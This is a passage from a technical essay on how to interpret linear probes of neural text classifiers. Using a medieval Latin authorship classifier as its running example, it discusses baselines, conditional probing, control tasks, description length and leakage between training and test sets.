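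Because about six passages in seven are literary, the average accuracy is a poor measure of how well the probe recognises letters. If all five errors were letters that the probe called literary, accuracy would still be 97.9 per cent, but the probe would have found only 30 of the 35 letters, a recall of about 86 per cent. Balanced accuracy, the average of the recall for each class, would be about 93 per cent. A classifier that always answered "literary" would have a balanced accuracy of 50 per cent.

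The published precision allows a guess at how the five errors were distributed. Precision for a class is the share of passages assigned to it that really belong there, and Setzu and colleagues seem to average it over the classes in proportion to their size. If all five errors were letters mistaken for literary works, the precision would be 100 per cent for letters and 211/216 for literary works. The average would be 0.9801, which would appear as 0.980 in a table that cuts numbers off at three decimals, but they report 0.979. With 35 letters in the test set, only two, three or four errors on letters would produce the reported figure. In that case the probe found 31 to 33 of the letters, a recall of 89 to 94 per cent. This inference is uncertain because it depends on the third decimal of one figure. A confusion matrix, a table that counts each kind of error, would show the actual distribution.

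If the estimate is right, it is the study's best evidence that the vectors contain something about genre beyond the author's identity. Knowing the author is only enough to find Pier's 24 letters. A probe that found at least 31 must also have found at least seven of the 11 or so letters by Dante or Boccaccio.

A proper test counts only the passages on which the probe and the author rule disagree. Suppose the probe missed three letters and two literary passages. If the three letters were by Dante or Boccaccio, the author rule missed them too, and where the two disagreed, the probe was right about eight times and the author rule twice. If the letters were Pier's, the probe was right about 11 times and the author rule five times. An exact two-sided test gives p-values between 0.04 and 0.21, depending on how the probe's errors were divided and whether Dante and Boccaccio wrote 11 or 12 of the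 letters. The probe's advantage over the author rule is probably real, but 246 passages are too few to be confident about it.

The baseline also has sampling error. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, used probes to test whether language models had seen benchmark questions during training, and subtracted an estimated baseline from the probe's accuracy. One result was significant at p = 0.0075 when he treated the baseline as fixed. When he included the variation in the baseline, p rose to 0.0745 and he drew no conclusion. In the Latin test set, the number of letters by Dante and Boccaccio could easily be 6 or 17 instead of 11 or 12, which would move the label-only baseline by several points. Scoring the probe and the baseline on the same passages removes much of this problem. *Represented but misread* (2026) does this by comparing authorship probes on language models with simpler baselines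 under one cross-validation scheme.

### Holding the author fixed

The simplest way to exclude authorship is to fit and test a probe on one author's passages. Kumar and colleagues recommend this for obtaining a "clean" probe, since a property can't be correlated with a label that never changes. Only Dante and Boccaccio wrote in both genres, and by the word counts, about 22 of the roughly 2,456 passages available for probing come from Dante's letters and about 94 from Boccaccio's. The base rate would be 83.4 per cent for Dante and 90.6 per cent for Boccaccio. All the evidence would come from 36 letters, which is too few for Dante and barely enough for Boccaccio.

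Controls of this kind can change results a great deal. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, probed Qwen3-1.7B just before it answered a factual question, to predict whether the answer would be correct. The 784 questions fell into three categories: well-known facts (62 per cent answered correctly), obscure facts (33 per cent) and facts from after the model's training data ended (19.5 per cent). Always predicting a wrong answer would be right 70 per cent of the time. By the formula above, predicting from the category alone would be right 74.5 per cent of the time.

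Kazei compared the probe with the strongest of four baselines, one of which included the category. The probe beat that baseline by 2.4 points across all the questions, which was within the variation between test folds. On the obscure questions alone, it scored 2.5 points lower than the baseline. A second probe that distinguished upcoming refusals from wrong answers in the same model kept an advantage of 7.4 points. Kazei also reports balanced accuracy for that probe (0.874), because always predicting a wrong answer would have been correct 73 per cent of the time.

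### Conditional probing

Probing within one author discards most of the data. Conditional probing, which Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) introduced in a paper of that name, keeps it all and gives the label to the probe as an extra input. The researcher fits two probes. One receives the baseline B together with the document vector h, and the other receives B together with a list of zeros in place of h. The result is the difference in their performance:

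conditional performance = Perf([B; h]) − Perf([B; 0])

The more usual comparison, Perf(h) − Perf(B), can mislead when h and B contain different information. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of a vector that encodes a word's part of speech only when the word alone doesn't determine it. Few words are ambiguous, so this vector would score worse than a baseline given only the word, making the difference negative. The conditional version measures what h adds to B, without penalising h for lacking what B already contains.

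In RoBERTa, with the network's initial word vectors as the baseline, the usual comparison suggested that information about parts of speech faded in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the information already in the word vectors faded, and the rest persisted much deeper into the network.

Hewitt and colleagues measure performance by cross-entropy, the average that fitting a probe minimises, but they use logarithms to base 2, so the units are bits. The result then estimates how much h reduces uncertainty about the property beyond what B already does, counting only what the chosen kind of probe can extract.

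For the Latin classifier, B could be five numbers that mark the author. The zero-input probe would learn each author's proportion of letters. The other probe would receive the author and the document vector, 768 numbers in a network of the standard size, and compute

p(letter) = sigmoid(w·h + a_author + b)

where a_author is a separate constant for each author. The constants account for Pier writing only letters and for Benvenuto and Pietro writing none. The weights w then matter mainly for Dante and Boccaccio, where they help only if some direction in the vectors separates letters from literary works by the same person.

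The word counts limit how much the vector can add to authorship in predicting genre. Knowing the author reduces the uncertainty about a passage's genre by 63 per cent, from 0.593 bits to 0.218 bits. The vector can therefore add at most 0.218 bits of information and 4.7 points of accuracy. The probe would have to fit more than 700 weights to some 2,200 training passages, of which about 104 are from letters by Dante and Boccaccio. A gain near zero could mean that the vectors contain no further information about genre, or merely that the probe had too few letter passages to find it.

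This limit is what Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls headroom. He proposes reading a probe's score against a floor, which is what some declared simple information already predicts, and a ceiling, which is the most that the full input could predict. The normalised score is

(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg defines this calculation for the share of variance explained, but it also works roughly for accuracy. With a floor of 95.3 per cent and a ceiling of 100 per cent, the Latin probe closes about 57 per cent of the gap between them. If some passages can't be classified correctly even from the full text, the ceiling is lower and the probe closes a larger share of the gap.

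Garg also shows that a conditional gain can shrink for reasons unrelated to the network. He trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies, then tested them on noisier studies. The conditional gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31, but the headroom also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33, so the networks still recovered about 95 per cent of what was available. For the same reason, the gain on the Latin corpus should not be compared directly with the gain on a corpus in which every author wrote both letters and treatises. Knowing the author would reveal less about genre in that corpus, so the same quality of representation would produce a larger gain.

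A conditional gain should also be reported with an uncertainty interval. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) uses a language model's internal vectors to predict in which of 135 families of physics problems the model is sensitive to shortcuts. It measures performance by AUROC, the probability that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen sensitive family above a randomly chosen insensitive one. Adding the vectors to a predictor built without them raised AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772, but the 95 per cent interval for the gain ran from −0.001 to 0.137. The gain may be real, but 135 families are too few to rule out zero gain.

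The main classifier's output scores could also serve as the baseline, and they may make the test harder because they may reveal more than the author's name does. If the output layer is linear and the probe uses the same vector, h, each score is a weighted sum of the numbers in h. A probe given both the scores and h can then compute only what it could compute from h alone, apart from the effect of the penalty on large weights. The conditional gain becomes Perf(h) − Perf(scores), the difference in performance between a probe on the whole vector and a probe on five numbers derived from it.

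Such a gain would weaken the case that the classifier uses genre. The scores already contain everything that the output layer takes from h, so any improvement must come from directions in h that the output layer doesn't use. A gain of zero wouldn't settle whether the classifier uses genre either, because the scores could predict genre just by identifying Pier della Vigna. This reasoning is only approximate if the Latin network has a nonlinear step before its output weights.

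## Separating what the classifier adds from what the probe and the text supply

Alain and Bengio's point that a layer can lose information but never gain any also applies to the network as a whole, so a document vector cannot contain more information about genre than the text does. The mutual information I(Z; X) is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Z. If Z is the genre, X the text and h the document vector, then

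I(Z; h) ≤ I(Z; X)

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) shows that BERT's vectors contain as much information as the sentence itself, on the mild assumption that BERT never gives two different inputs the same vectors. One could then in principle recover each sentence from its vectors. The same argument applies to document vectors, except that the Latin classifier receives only the first 512 tokens of each document.

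Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a perfect probe would measure a property of the language, not of the network. A perfect genre probe would score the same on the raw text, an untrained network and the finished classifier. Real probes are limited in form and data, so their scores differ between inputs and measure how easily a particular kind of probe can read the genre. The researchers call this ease of extraction and say it needs a more rigorous definition, but don't offer one. For an authorship classifier, the practical question is whether genre is easy to read because of the wording of the texts, pretraining, fine-tuning on author labels, or the fitting of the probe.

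Pimentel and colleagues measured how much BERT adds to a simple baseline by estimating how much information its vectors contain about a word's part of speech in eleven languages. The baseline was fastText embeddings, which give a word the same vector in every sentence. The estimate for BERT was higher in only five languages, and level or slightly lower in the other six. In theory BERT's vectors can't contain less information than fastText's, because BERT's vector for a word also determines which word it is. The lower estimates arose because the probes fitted the fastText vectors better from the data they had. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) shows that such a comparison is reliable when the two probes come about equally close to the best possible fit, so the probe for each kind of vector needs to be tuned separately.

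### Five inputs for the same probe

A researcher can find where a genre score comes from by fitting the same kind of probe to a series of inputs, each adding one component to the one before.

| Input to the probe | New ingredient | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Word or character frequencies | the wording itself | Can a linear classifier find the genre without any network? |
| Average of the network's input embeddings | vectors learned for each token in pretraining | Does knowledge about individual words help? |
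| Document vector, layers with random weights | the mixing of tokens by the layers | Does the architecture help before it has learned anything? |
| Document vector, pretrained network | weights learned from unlabelled text | Does general language training help? |
| Document vector, fine-tuned classifier | weights adjusted to author labels | Did training on authors help? |

Word frequencies alone may distinguish genres well. The *Epistle to Cangrande* opens by addressing a "Magnifico atque victorioso domino" (magnificent and victorious lord), and counting such titles could be enough to pick out many letters. Setzu and colleagues already had a support vector machine, which could be trained on genre labels to give a baseline for the network's vectors. If it reached 97 per cent, very little of the 97.9 per cent could be credited to the network.

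The averaged embeddings may do worse than the word frequencies, because averaging compresses thousands of separate counts into 768 numbers. Performance therefore may not improve at every step in the table.

Networks with random layers can be surprisingly strong baselines. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) compared the language model ELMo with a copy that kept its word embeddings but had random weights in every layer above them. A probe for the grammatical relation between two words was 80.9 per cent accurate on the embeddings, 90.3 per cent on the first random layer and 94.0 per cent on the first trained layer, so the random layer supplied 9.4 of the 13.1 points gained. For phrase type, the accuracies were 75.9, 77.6 and 86.4 per cent, and the random layer supplied only 1.7 of the 10.5 points. The random layer's contribution varies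 too much between properties to be guessed for genre.

Probing both the pretrained network and the fine-tuned classifier tests whether training on author labels added the genre information. Setzu and colleagues started from a published Latin version of RoBERTa, so anyone could probe it before fine-tuning. The fairest test would use the 273 passages held out from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning might make genre easier to detect, because genre correlates with authorship in this corpus, or it might discard some of the genre information learned in pretraining.

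If every input scores above 95 per cent, a one-point difference is only two or three passages in the Latin probe's test set. Researchers can widen the gaps between scores by giving the probes less training data. Hewitt and Liang report an earlier experiment by Zhang and Bowman, in which untrained networks came close to trained ones at predicting parts of speech until the probe had fewer training examples.

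### A partial series on song lyrics

In *Ghost in the Encoder*, Vohra, Kyirong and colleagues (2026) ran part of this series on ACE-Step 1.5, a model that turns lyrics into recorded songs. Its lyric encoder is an eight-layer transformer that receives the lyrics as pretrained token embeddings from the language model Qwen3. To test whether the encoder's vectors reveal whose lyrics it is processing, the researchers collected 20 popular songs by each of 100 artists, with 20 artists in each of five genres, and replaced any mention of an artist's own name with similar-sounding words. They averaged the vectors of all tokens in each song, then fitted a logistic regression to predict the artist from these averages.

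| Input to the probe | Accuracy for artist | Accuracy for genre |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.010 | 0.200 |
| Word frequencies | 0.085 | not reported |
| Averaged Qwen3 embeddings | 0.153 | not reported |
| Lyric encoder with random weights | not tested | not tested |
| Trained lyric encoder | 0.344 | 0.764 |

The probe scored 0.008, about what guessing gives, on the part of the model that handles a written description of the song, which was switched off. So the probe does not find artists where there is no information about them. Within the encoder, accuracy rose with depth to 0.361 at layer 5 and then levelled off.

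Vohra and colleagues conclude that the encoder learned the artist signal in training rather than inheriting it from the embeddings. The rise from 0.153 to 0.344 supports this, but they did not test an encoder with random weights, so they can't say how much of the rise is due to learning. In ELMo, random layers supplied between a sixth and seven-tenths of the gain. Vohra and colleagues also chose songs that were likely to be in the model's training data, so the encoder may have memorised some of the lyrics, and its vectors for unfamiliar songs might reveal less about the artist.

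The genre score of 0.764 is higher than the artist score but harder to interpret. It is about four times chance, whereas the artist score is 34 times chance. Nobody knows how well word frequencies would predict genre, and hip-hop probably has a recognisable vocabulary.

Some of the genre score could also come from artist information, because each artist in the collection has only one genre. If the artist probe's errors fell evenly on the other 99 artists, its answers would imply the right genre 47 per cent of the time. The true figure is probably higher, since confusing two country singers is easier than confusing a country singer with a rapper. Vohra and colleagues did check the reverse possibility, that the artist probe was merely detecting genre. Within a single genre of 20 artists, it named the right artist between 34 per cent (country) and 59 per cent (hip-hop) of the time, compared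 with 5 per cent for guessing.

### Control tasks and selectivity

The comparisons above change the probe's input. A control task keeps the input and changes the labels, to measure how much the probe can learn by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, drew a random part of speech for every word in the vocabulary and attached it to every occurrence of that word, whatever its role in the sentence. "Dog" might be an adverb throughout. The random labels come in roughly the same proportions as the real ones but follow no rule of grammar, so a probe has to learn them word by word. The measure of interest is

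selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe and input | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, ELMo layer 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear, untrained layers on ELMo's embeddings | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The nonlinear probe is 0.1 points better than the linear one on real parts of speech, but it learns arbitrary labels almost as well as real ones, so we can learn little about the vectors from its accuracy. In the last two rows, ELMo's second layer is only 0.3 points ahead of the untrained layers on the real task, but its selectivity is nearly 11 points higher. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe on the untrained layers relies more on recognising individual words.

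Pimentel and colleagues object that the best possible solution to a control task is a lookup table, so selectivity penalises a probe for memorising well. They see no reason for this penalty, since knowing a language includes having memorised its words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether the control score is a property of the probe. It reports 74.5 per cent accuracy on a control task for a probing method that had looked highly selective by other measures, and attributes the contradiction to the assumption that the vectors cannot help a probe learn random labels. This criticism seems right, because vectors that make words easy to identify also make random word labels easy to learn. The table supports it, since the linear probe's control score varies between 65 and 76 per cent depending on which vectors it receives. Selectivity is therefore most useful for choosing between probes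 on the same vectors. Despite the objections, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives it as the baseline for probes, and *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses it to interpret probes for parts of speech.

Carrying the idea over to documents takes some care, because words recur and passages do not. If each passage had its own random label, no probe could predict the labels of held-out passages, and the control would score no better than the base rate for any probe. The random label has to belong to something that appears in both training and test data, such as a work. For the Latin corpus, the researcher would:

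1. randomly label each of the 182 letters and nine literary works "letter" or "literary";
2. give every passage the label of the work it comes from;
3. fit and test the probe exactly as for the real genres, on the same split;
4. repeat this with many random labellings and subtract the average control score from the real one.

A linear probe could well do this easily. A linear classifier in 768 dimensions can separate up to 769 points in general position however they are labelled, and there are only 191 works. If each work's passages lie close together, the probe can fit almost any labelling of the works. A high control score would mean that, on a random split, the probe could have reached much of its 97.9 per cent by recognising works that were also in its training data.

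The repetition in step 4 is needed because nine works supply about 86 per cent of the words. If each work has a 14.3 per cent chance of being labelled a "letter", to match the real proportions, all nine will be labelled "literary" in about one labelling out of four. About 98 per cent of the passages would then have the same label, and any probe would score highly. Each control score should therefore be compared with the base rate of its own labelling.

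*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a second kind of control that suits authorship well. Its probes predict whether transplanting an internal vector from a language model's written reasoning will succeed, which depends partly on the vector's position in the reasoning. One control gives all vectors at a position the same random label. The other shuffles the real labels among vectors at the same position, so a probe can learn only how often transplants succeed at each position. All 50 main probes beat this shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one language model and 0.263 for the other.

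For genre, the equivalent control is to shuffle the genre labels among passages by the same author. This leaves the labels for Pier, Benvenuto and Pietro unchanged and scrambles only those for Dante and Boccaccio. A probe fitted to the shuffled labels can learn little except each author's proportion of letters, so it should score close to the label-only baseline. The control has the advantage of using the same vectors, probe and number of letters as the real task.

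### Description length

Voita and Titov propose measuring how much effort a probe needs to reach its score. In their setup, a sender has the document vectors and their genre labels, a receiver has only the vectors, and the sender must transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. An optimal code uses −log₂ p bits for a label to which the probe gives probability p, so the labels take few bits to send when the probe is confident and correct.

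The receiver also needs the probe. In the method that Voita and Titov call online coding, the sender transmits the first block of labels without a probe. Both sides then fit the same probe to those labels and use it to encode the next block, refit it to everything sent so far, and continue until all the labels have arrived. The total cost in bits is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their vectors)

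Here K is the number of possible labels, tᵢ is the number of labels sent by the end of block i, pᵢ is the probe fitted to those labels, and the sum runs over every block but the last.

The following example has eight texts of two genres and two sets of vectors, P and Q. The probabilities in the block are those the probe assigns to each text's true genre.

| Texts sent | Probe fitted to | P: probability | P: bits | Q: probability | Q: bits |
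|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | no texts | none | 2.00 | none | 2.00 |
| 3–4 | 2 texts | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.5 | 2.00 |
| 5–8 | 4 texts | 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.6 | 2.95 |
| Total | | | 3.25 | | 6.95 |

Sending eight labels without a probe would take 8 bits. Both final probes have 100% accuracy on the last four texts, but sending the labels takes less than half as many bits with P because the probe learns the genres from fewer texts and predicts them with more confidence.

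In Voita and Titov's experiments, description length distinguished cases that accuracy did not. On ELMo's word embeddings, a nonlinear probe learned random control labels more accurately (96.3 per cent) than real parts of speech (93.7 per cent), but the control labels took 302 kilobits to send and the real ones 173. Across the ten probe designs they tried on these embeddings, the control task had higher accuracy than the real one in eight, but never a shorter description length. In recognising names of people and places, trained ELMo was only 1.5 points more accurate than its copy with random layers (95.0 against 93.5), but the labels took about 30 per cent more bits with the copy. A second method, which also counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights, led to similar conclusions.

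Transmitting the Latin probe's 2,456 labels at one bit each would take 2,456 bits. By the word counts, a sender who used only the overall proportion of passages that are letters would need about 1,460 bits, and one who knew each passage's author would need about 535. A document vector that brought the total below 535 bits would clearly contain information about genre beyond authorship, although the test is severe because the probe has to learn from scratch within that total. Voita and Titov's first block is 0.1 per cent of the data, here two passages, which would usually include no letters. A corpus this small needs a larger first block and an average over several random orders.

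Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, measured effort by the number of dimensions a probe needs. On ELMo's first layer, a nonlinear probe needed a projection onto 5 dimensions to come within five points of its best accuracy on parts of speech, and 256 dimensions to do the same on the control labels. This measure is of little help for the two-way genre question, because a linear probe with two classes always uses a single direction. It could be useful if someone divided the literary works into commentaries, treatises and biographies.

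### Linear readout from random features

A theoretical result from October 2026 cast further doubt on high probe scores. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, note that a linear probe can read almost any sufficiently smooth property of the input from a wide enough network with random weights. If the property belongs to the family of functions that the random features approximate as their number grows, then with high probability some weighted sum of enough features will come as close to it as one likes. The theory doesn't specify how many features are enough in practice. In their simulation, a network received a scrambled version of two hidden numbers, and about 100 random features were enough for a linear probe to recover both numbers almost perfectly.

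To tell trained vectors from random ones, they reverse the direction of prediction and ask how much of the variation in the vectors the property can explain:

R²_rev = 1 − E‖h − ĥ(z)‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average vector and ĥ(z) is the best linear prediction of the vector from the property z. With 1,024 features, a network trained to reveal the two numbers scored 0.99 on this reverse prediction, from property to vector, when training also penalised large weights, and 0.78 when it didn't. Random features levelled off near 0.2. The ordinary probe, which predicts the property from the vector, did equally well in all three cases.

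For genre, the best prediction of a vector is the average vector of its genre. In the toy example, the four training texts are letters at (2, 1) and (3, 0) and commentaries at (0, 2) and (1, 3), so the genre averages are (2.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 2.5). The mean squared distance of the texts from their genre average is 0.5, and from the overall average it is 2.5, so R²_rev is 1 − 0.5/2.5 = 0.8. Kutluozen and colleagues also derive a ceiling, which for a single property is the share of variance along the direction in which the vectors vary most. Here that share is 0.9, so genre explains 89 per cent of the variance that a single property could explain.

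Apart from the simulation, all their experiments used vision models. They tested six pretrained vision transformers on computer-generated scenes with known contents, and two of the six on several other image collections. The pretrained networks had more structure than random features would give, but the known properties were far from dominating the networks' vectors. These proportions may not hold for text classifiers. In Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues' probes of Mistral-7B, for example, random weights did not match trained ones.

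The reverse test can also mislead where genre and authorship overlap. If Pier della Vigna's passages lie far from everyone else's, genre will explain much of the variation simply because most of the letters are his. Kutluozen and colleagues caution that a high reverse score does not establish that a network is organised around a property. A low score doesn't show that the property is missing, since a property the network stores along a curve also scores low.

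### What low scores mean

The word-length probe's 48.7 per cent looks far worse than the genre probe's 97.9, but one probe chose among six groups and the other between two. A better comparison asks how much information each score guarantees. By Fano's inequality, a result from information theory, a probe with error rate e on K possible answers has extracted at least

H(Z) − H(e) − e log₂(K − 1)

bits about the property, where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property beforehand and H(e) is the uncertainty about whether the probe is right. If the six word-length groups are equally large, H(Z) is 2.58 bits and the guarantee is 0.39 bits. For genre, H(Z) is only 0.59 bits by the word counts, and the guarantee is 0.45 bits. On this measure the "poor" result and the near-perfect one are almost equal. With one dominant group, the word-length probe would guarantee much less.

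Probing the pretrained network would help here too. If it scored 65 per cent on the same groups, fine-tuning on authors would have made word lengths harder for a linear probe to detect. If it also scored about 49 per cent, the low score would more likely be due to the groups or to the limits of a linear probe.

A linear probe can also completely miss a property that the classifier detects. One small text classifier, built as an exercise, detects eight features of a short text, such as whether it is a question or mentions food. At one of its hidden layers, linear probes detected seven of the features almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.995. For the eighth, whether the text mentions a country, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.487, no better than chance, while a small nonlinear probe had an AUROC of 0.987. The classifier itself detected countries with over 95 per cent accuracy.

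The layer stored food and country on the same direction. The projection onto it was positive when the text mentioned food and negative when it didn't. It was near zero when the text mentioned a country and far from zero, on either side, when it didn't. A linear probe can't pick out the middle of a direction, because its weighted sum only rises or falls along it. The square of the projection can, and it predicted countries with an AUROC of 0.976. Later layers in this classifier are nonlinear, so they can also compute this kind of function. A classifier with a linear output layer could not use a property stored this way in its final document vector, so it matters less if a linear probe misses a property there than at an earlier layer.

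It is unclear how often ordinary networks store properties in this way. Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *DirectProbe*, developed a test that does not involve fitting a classifier. It merges neighbouring training examples with the same label into clusters for as long as the clusters of different labels don't overlap. If there are as many clusters as labels, linear boundaries can separate them. For 17 parts of speech, four of the five language models they tested gave 17 clusters and RoBERTa-large gave 1,487. They take this to mean that the best classifier for RoBERTa-large is not linear. But a linear classifier fitted 99.97 per cent of its training examples, so a linear probe would have missed almost nothing in practice, and a few awkward examples can produce many clusters. They also found that accuracy on another task varied by up to about 8 per cent between training runs of the same classifier,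 which is a reason to repeat a probe before interpreting a low score.

The way a document vector is computed can also lower a probe's score. When Vohra and colleagues switched on the component that writes a description of the song, the artist probe's accuracy fell from 0.344 at the lyric encoder's output to 0.085 at the next stage, where the model joins the lyric vectors to the description vectors. They point out that their probe used the average over all tokens, so the added vectors may have diluted the artist signal without removing it. The lyric encoder's output was the same with the component on or off.

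## Whether the probe finds genre, topic, source or single works

Setzu and colleagues fitted their probe to separate MedLatinEpi passages from MedLatinLit passages, and they called this difference "genre". But the two sub-corpora also differ in date, subject, editor and length, and the literary one contains only nine works by the five authors. A probe will use whichever of these differences makes the passages easiest to separate.

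### What else separates the two sub-corpora

The table compares the two sides for the five authors, using the list of works that Corbara and colleagues published.

| | Letters | Literary works |
|---|---|---|
| Number of texts | 182 | 9 |
| Average length | 532 words | 64,357 words |
| Approximate dates | 1220–1249 (Pier), 1304–1375 (Dante and Boccaccio) | 1304–1380 |
| Printed editions | 3 | 9 |

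Pier della Vigna's letters make up 67 per cent of the words on the letter side, and he wrote them at least fifty years before the oldest of the literary works. A probe that detected only early thirteenth-century Latin could find two-thirds of the letters without mistaking any literary passage for a letter. The subjects also differ, since Pier's letters deal with imperial politics and most of the literary text is about pagan gods or the *Divine Comedy*.

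The three letter collections and the nine works each come from a different printed edition. Medieval manuscripts had little punctuation, or used it inconsistently, so the punctuation in these texts is mostly the editors' own. Corbara and colleagues removed it for their experiments for this reason. An editor's full stops also determine where a ten-sentence passage ends, so the length of a passage depends partly on who edited it. The compilers converted some texts from scans and corrected them by hand, and any errors they missed would be peculiar to one work.

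Length could also be a clue if the researchers kept the incomplete block at the end of each letter. A letter of 532 words yields about two passages of average size, so short passages would then be much more common among letters than in works of 60,000 words.

Some of these clues do belong to genre. Judging by the word counts, nearly half of the letter passages include the opening of a letter, where the writer greets the recipient. Greetings are a convention of letter-writing, so most people would accept that a probe that detects them is detecting genre. A probe that detects one editor's commas would also score well on this corpus, but it would not have found a convention of letter-writing.

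### Recognising the work

The random split could have helped the probe to recognise individual works. Judging by word counts, Boccaccio's genealogy of the gods supplies about 720 of the 2,456 passages used for probing, and his life of Petrarch, the smallest of the nine works, supplies about seven. Practically every literary test passage therefore had others from the same work in the training portion, and even one from the life of Petrarch would have had about five. A probe that had learned the vocabulary of these nine books might fail on a work outside this set.

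For the letters, by contrast, keeping each text whole would change little. A letter yields only about two passages, so many test passages already had no training passage from the same letter. They did have training passages from the same edition, and each edition of letters contains only one author. A strict test therefore has to group the texts by edition, which gives 12 groups, three of letters and nine of literary works.

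Corbara and colleagues kept the segments of each text together when they tuned their verifiers, and withheld whole texts when they tested them. They set aside one text at a time and repeated the feature selection, tuning and training on the rest. In an earlier paper they had mistakenly included the test text in feature selection and tuning, and they changed the procedure after two anonymous reviewers objected.

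Their verifiers reached a macro F1 of 0.954 on letters but only 0.572 on literary works. The reported scores imply that the Dante verifier for literary works recognised one of his two treatises, missed the other, and wrongly attributed someone else's work to him. With a random split, Setzu and colleagues obtained an authorship accuracy of 97.8 per cent.

These figures are not directly comparable. One comes from yes-or-no decisions on 30 whole works and the other from choosing among five authors for 273 passages. Withholding one of Dante's treatises also leaves the classifier only the other as an example of his writing. Still, the contrast suggests that scores on random passages are weak evidence of how a classifier would do on a work it has never seen, such as a text whose authorship is disputed.

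### Withholding works and authors

To test a genre probe on new works, the researcher would:

1. set aside one literary work and one collection of letters;
2. fine-tune the main classifier on everything else;
3. fit the probe on the same remaining texts;
4. test the probe on the two groups set aside, and repeat for each of the 9 × 3 = 27 pairings.

Skipping the second step would leave the influence of the withheld works in the document vectors, even if the probe itself never saw them.

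The test set needs both genres because a probe that called everything literary would be 100 per cent accurate on a withheld literary work. Literary passages outnumber letters by about six to one, so the fitted constant will tend to favour "literary", and an unfamiliar passage that contains none of the learned clues will get that label. The withheld letters are therefore the informative part of the test, but there are only three collections of them.

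In a second design, the researcher withholds one author, fitting the genre probe on Boccaccio, Pier, Benvenuto and Pietro and testing it on Dante. Dante suits this test because he wrote both letters (1304–1315) and treatises (1304–1319), so neither author nor period separates the genres within his work. The probe also can't have learned the habits of Dante's editors, except where other editors share them. Passage length could still help the probe, because short leftover blocks would mark a letter by anyone, so it would be wise to cut all passages to the same number of words.

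The test can detect the extreme case described earlier, in which the document vector contains only one number for each author. When Dante is left out of training, his number is zero in every training passage, so the probe gives it no weight. All his passages then get the same score, so the probe can't rank his letters above his treatises, and its AUROC on him is 0.5, which is chance. Its accuracy would still be about 83 per cent if that score fell on the literary side, because about five in six of his passages come from the treatises.

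If the vector also has a sixth number, 1 for a letter and 0 for anything else, the fit will put weight on it, because Boccaccio's author number doesn't distinguish his letters from his literary works. Dante's letters will then score higher than his treatises, and the AUROC will be 1. Whether the letters score above the threshold of 0.5 also depends on the constant, which comes from fitting the probe on other people's texts.

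Judging by the word counts, Dante supplies about 22 letter passages and 111 treatise passages. Even if these were independent, an AUROC from 0.37 to 0.63 would be compatible with chance, and they are not independent, because they come from only 12 letters and two treatises. Withholding Boccaccio instead would give about 94 letter passages and 907 literary ones to test on, but the probe would then learn letters almost entirely from Pier, with only Dante's 22 passages to separate genre from authorship. Both tests are easy to run, and if they agreed, the result would be much more convincing than either alone.

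### Two genre studies with different splits

Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues trained probes on Mistral-7B that reached a macro F1 of 0.98 on one collection of texts and 0.71 on another, which shows how much the results depend on the texts. For the first collection, they gave 669 prompts to a version of Mistral-7B trained to follow instructions. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then cut the resulting texts into passages and labelled them, and people reviewed the labels and removed mistakes. The second collection, CORE, is an established set of English web pages, whose fine-grained genre labels the researchers merged into eight.

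They fitted probes at every layer, both on the outputs of the attention and feed-forward steps and on the running vector that each layer adds to. The probes scored higher at deeper layers.

They attribute the gap between 0.98 and 0.71 to CORE having more categories, which are also more alike. That is plausible, and there are at least two further reasons. One is that macro F1 gives every category equal weight. CORE has 6,992 news reports but only 214 instructional pages, about 43 of which would be in the test set, and poor results on those few pages would pull the average down.

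The train-test split may also have helped the probes on the synthetic collection. Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues used 80 per cent of the data for training and 20 per cent for testing, and they describe no grouping of passages. The synthetic collection has about six passages per prompt. A random split could put passages from one generated text in both sets, and a probe could then match a test passage by subject to training passages from the same text, many of which would have the same label. On CORE, each page seems to have been a single item, so the probes had no such help. Keeping all passages from one prompt in the same set would be an easy way to check for this effect.

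They expected their control, a copy of the network with random weights, to rule this out. They reasoned that if the trained network beat the control, the probes would be relying on "true representations" and not on spurious correlation. The control can't show this, because it only tests whether training makes the categories easier to read, and training also makes topics easier to read. If recipes are always instructional, a trained network that represents food well will beat a random one at finding instructional text.

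Hicke and Mimno (2025) dealt with the problem in *Looking for the inner music* by withholding entire novels. They fine-tuned language models, rather than training linear probes on a frozen network, to name the author or genre of single sentences of 20 to 50 words. The authorship collection has 81 novels by 27 authors. The genre collection has 30 novels by 30 authors, six each of fantasy, historical fiction, horror, mystery and science fiction. They withheld one novel per author and one per genre for testing, and also tested on unseen sentences from the training novels.

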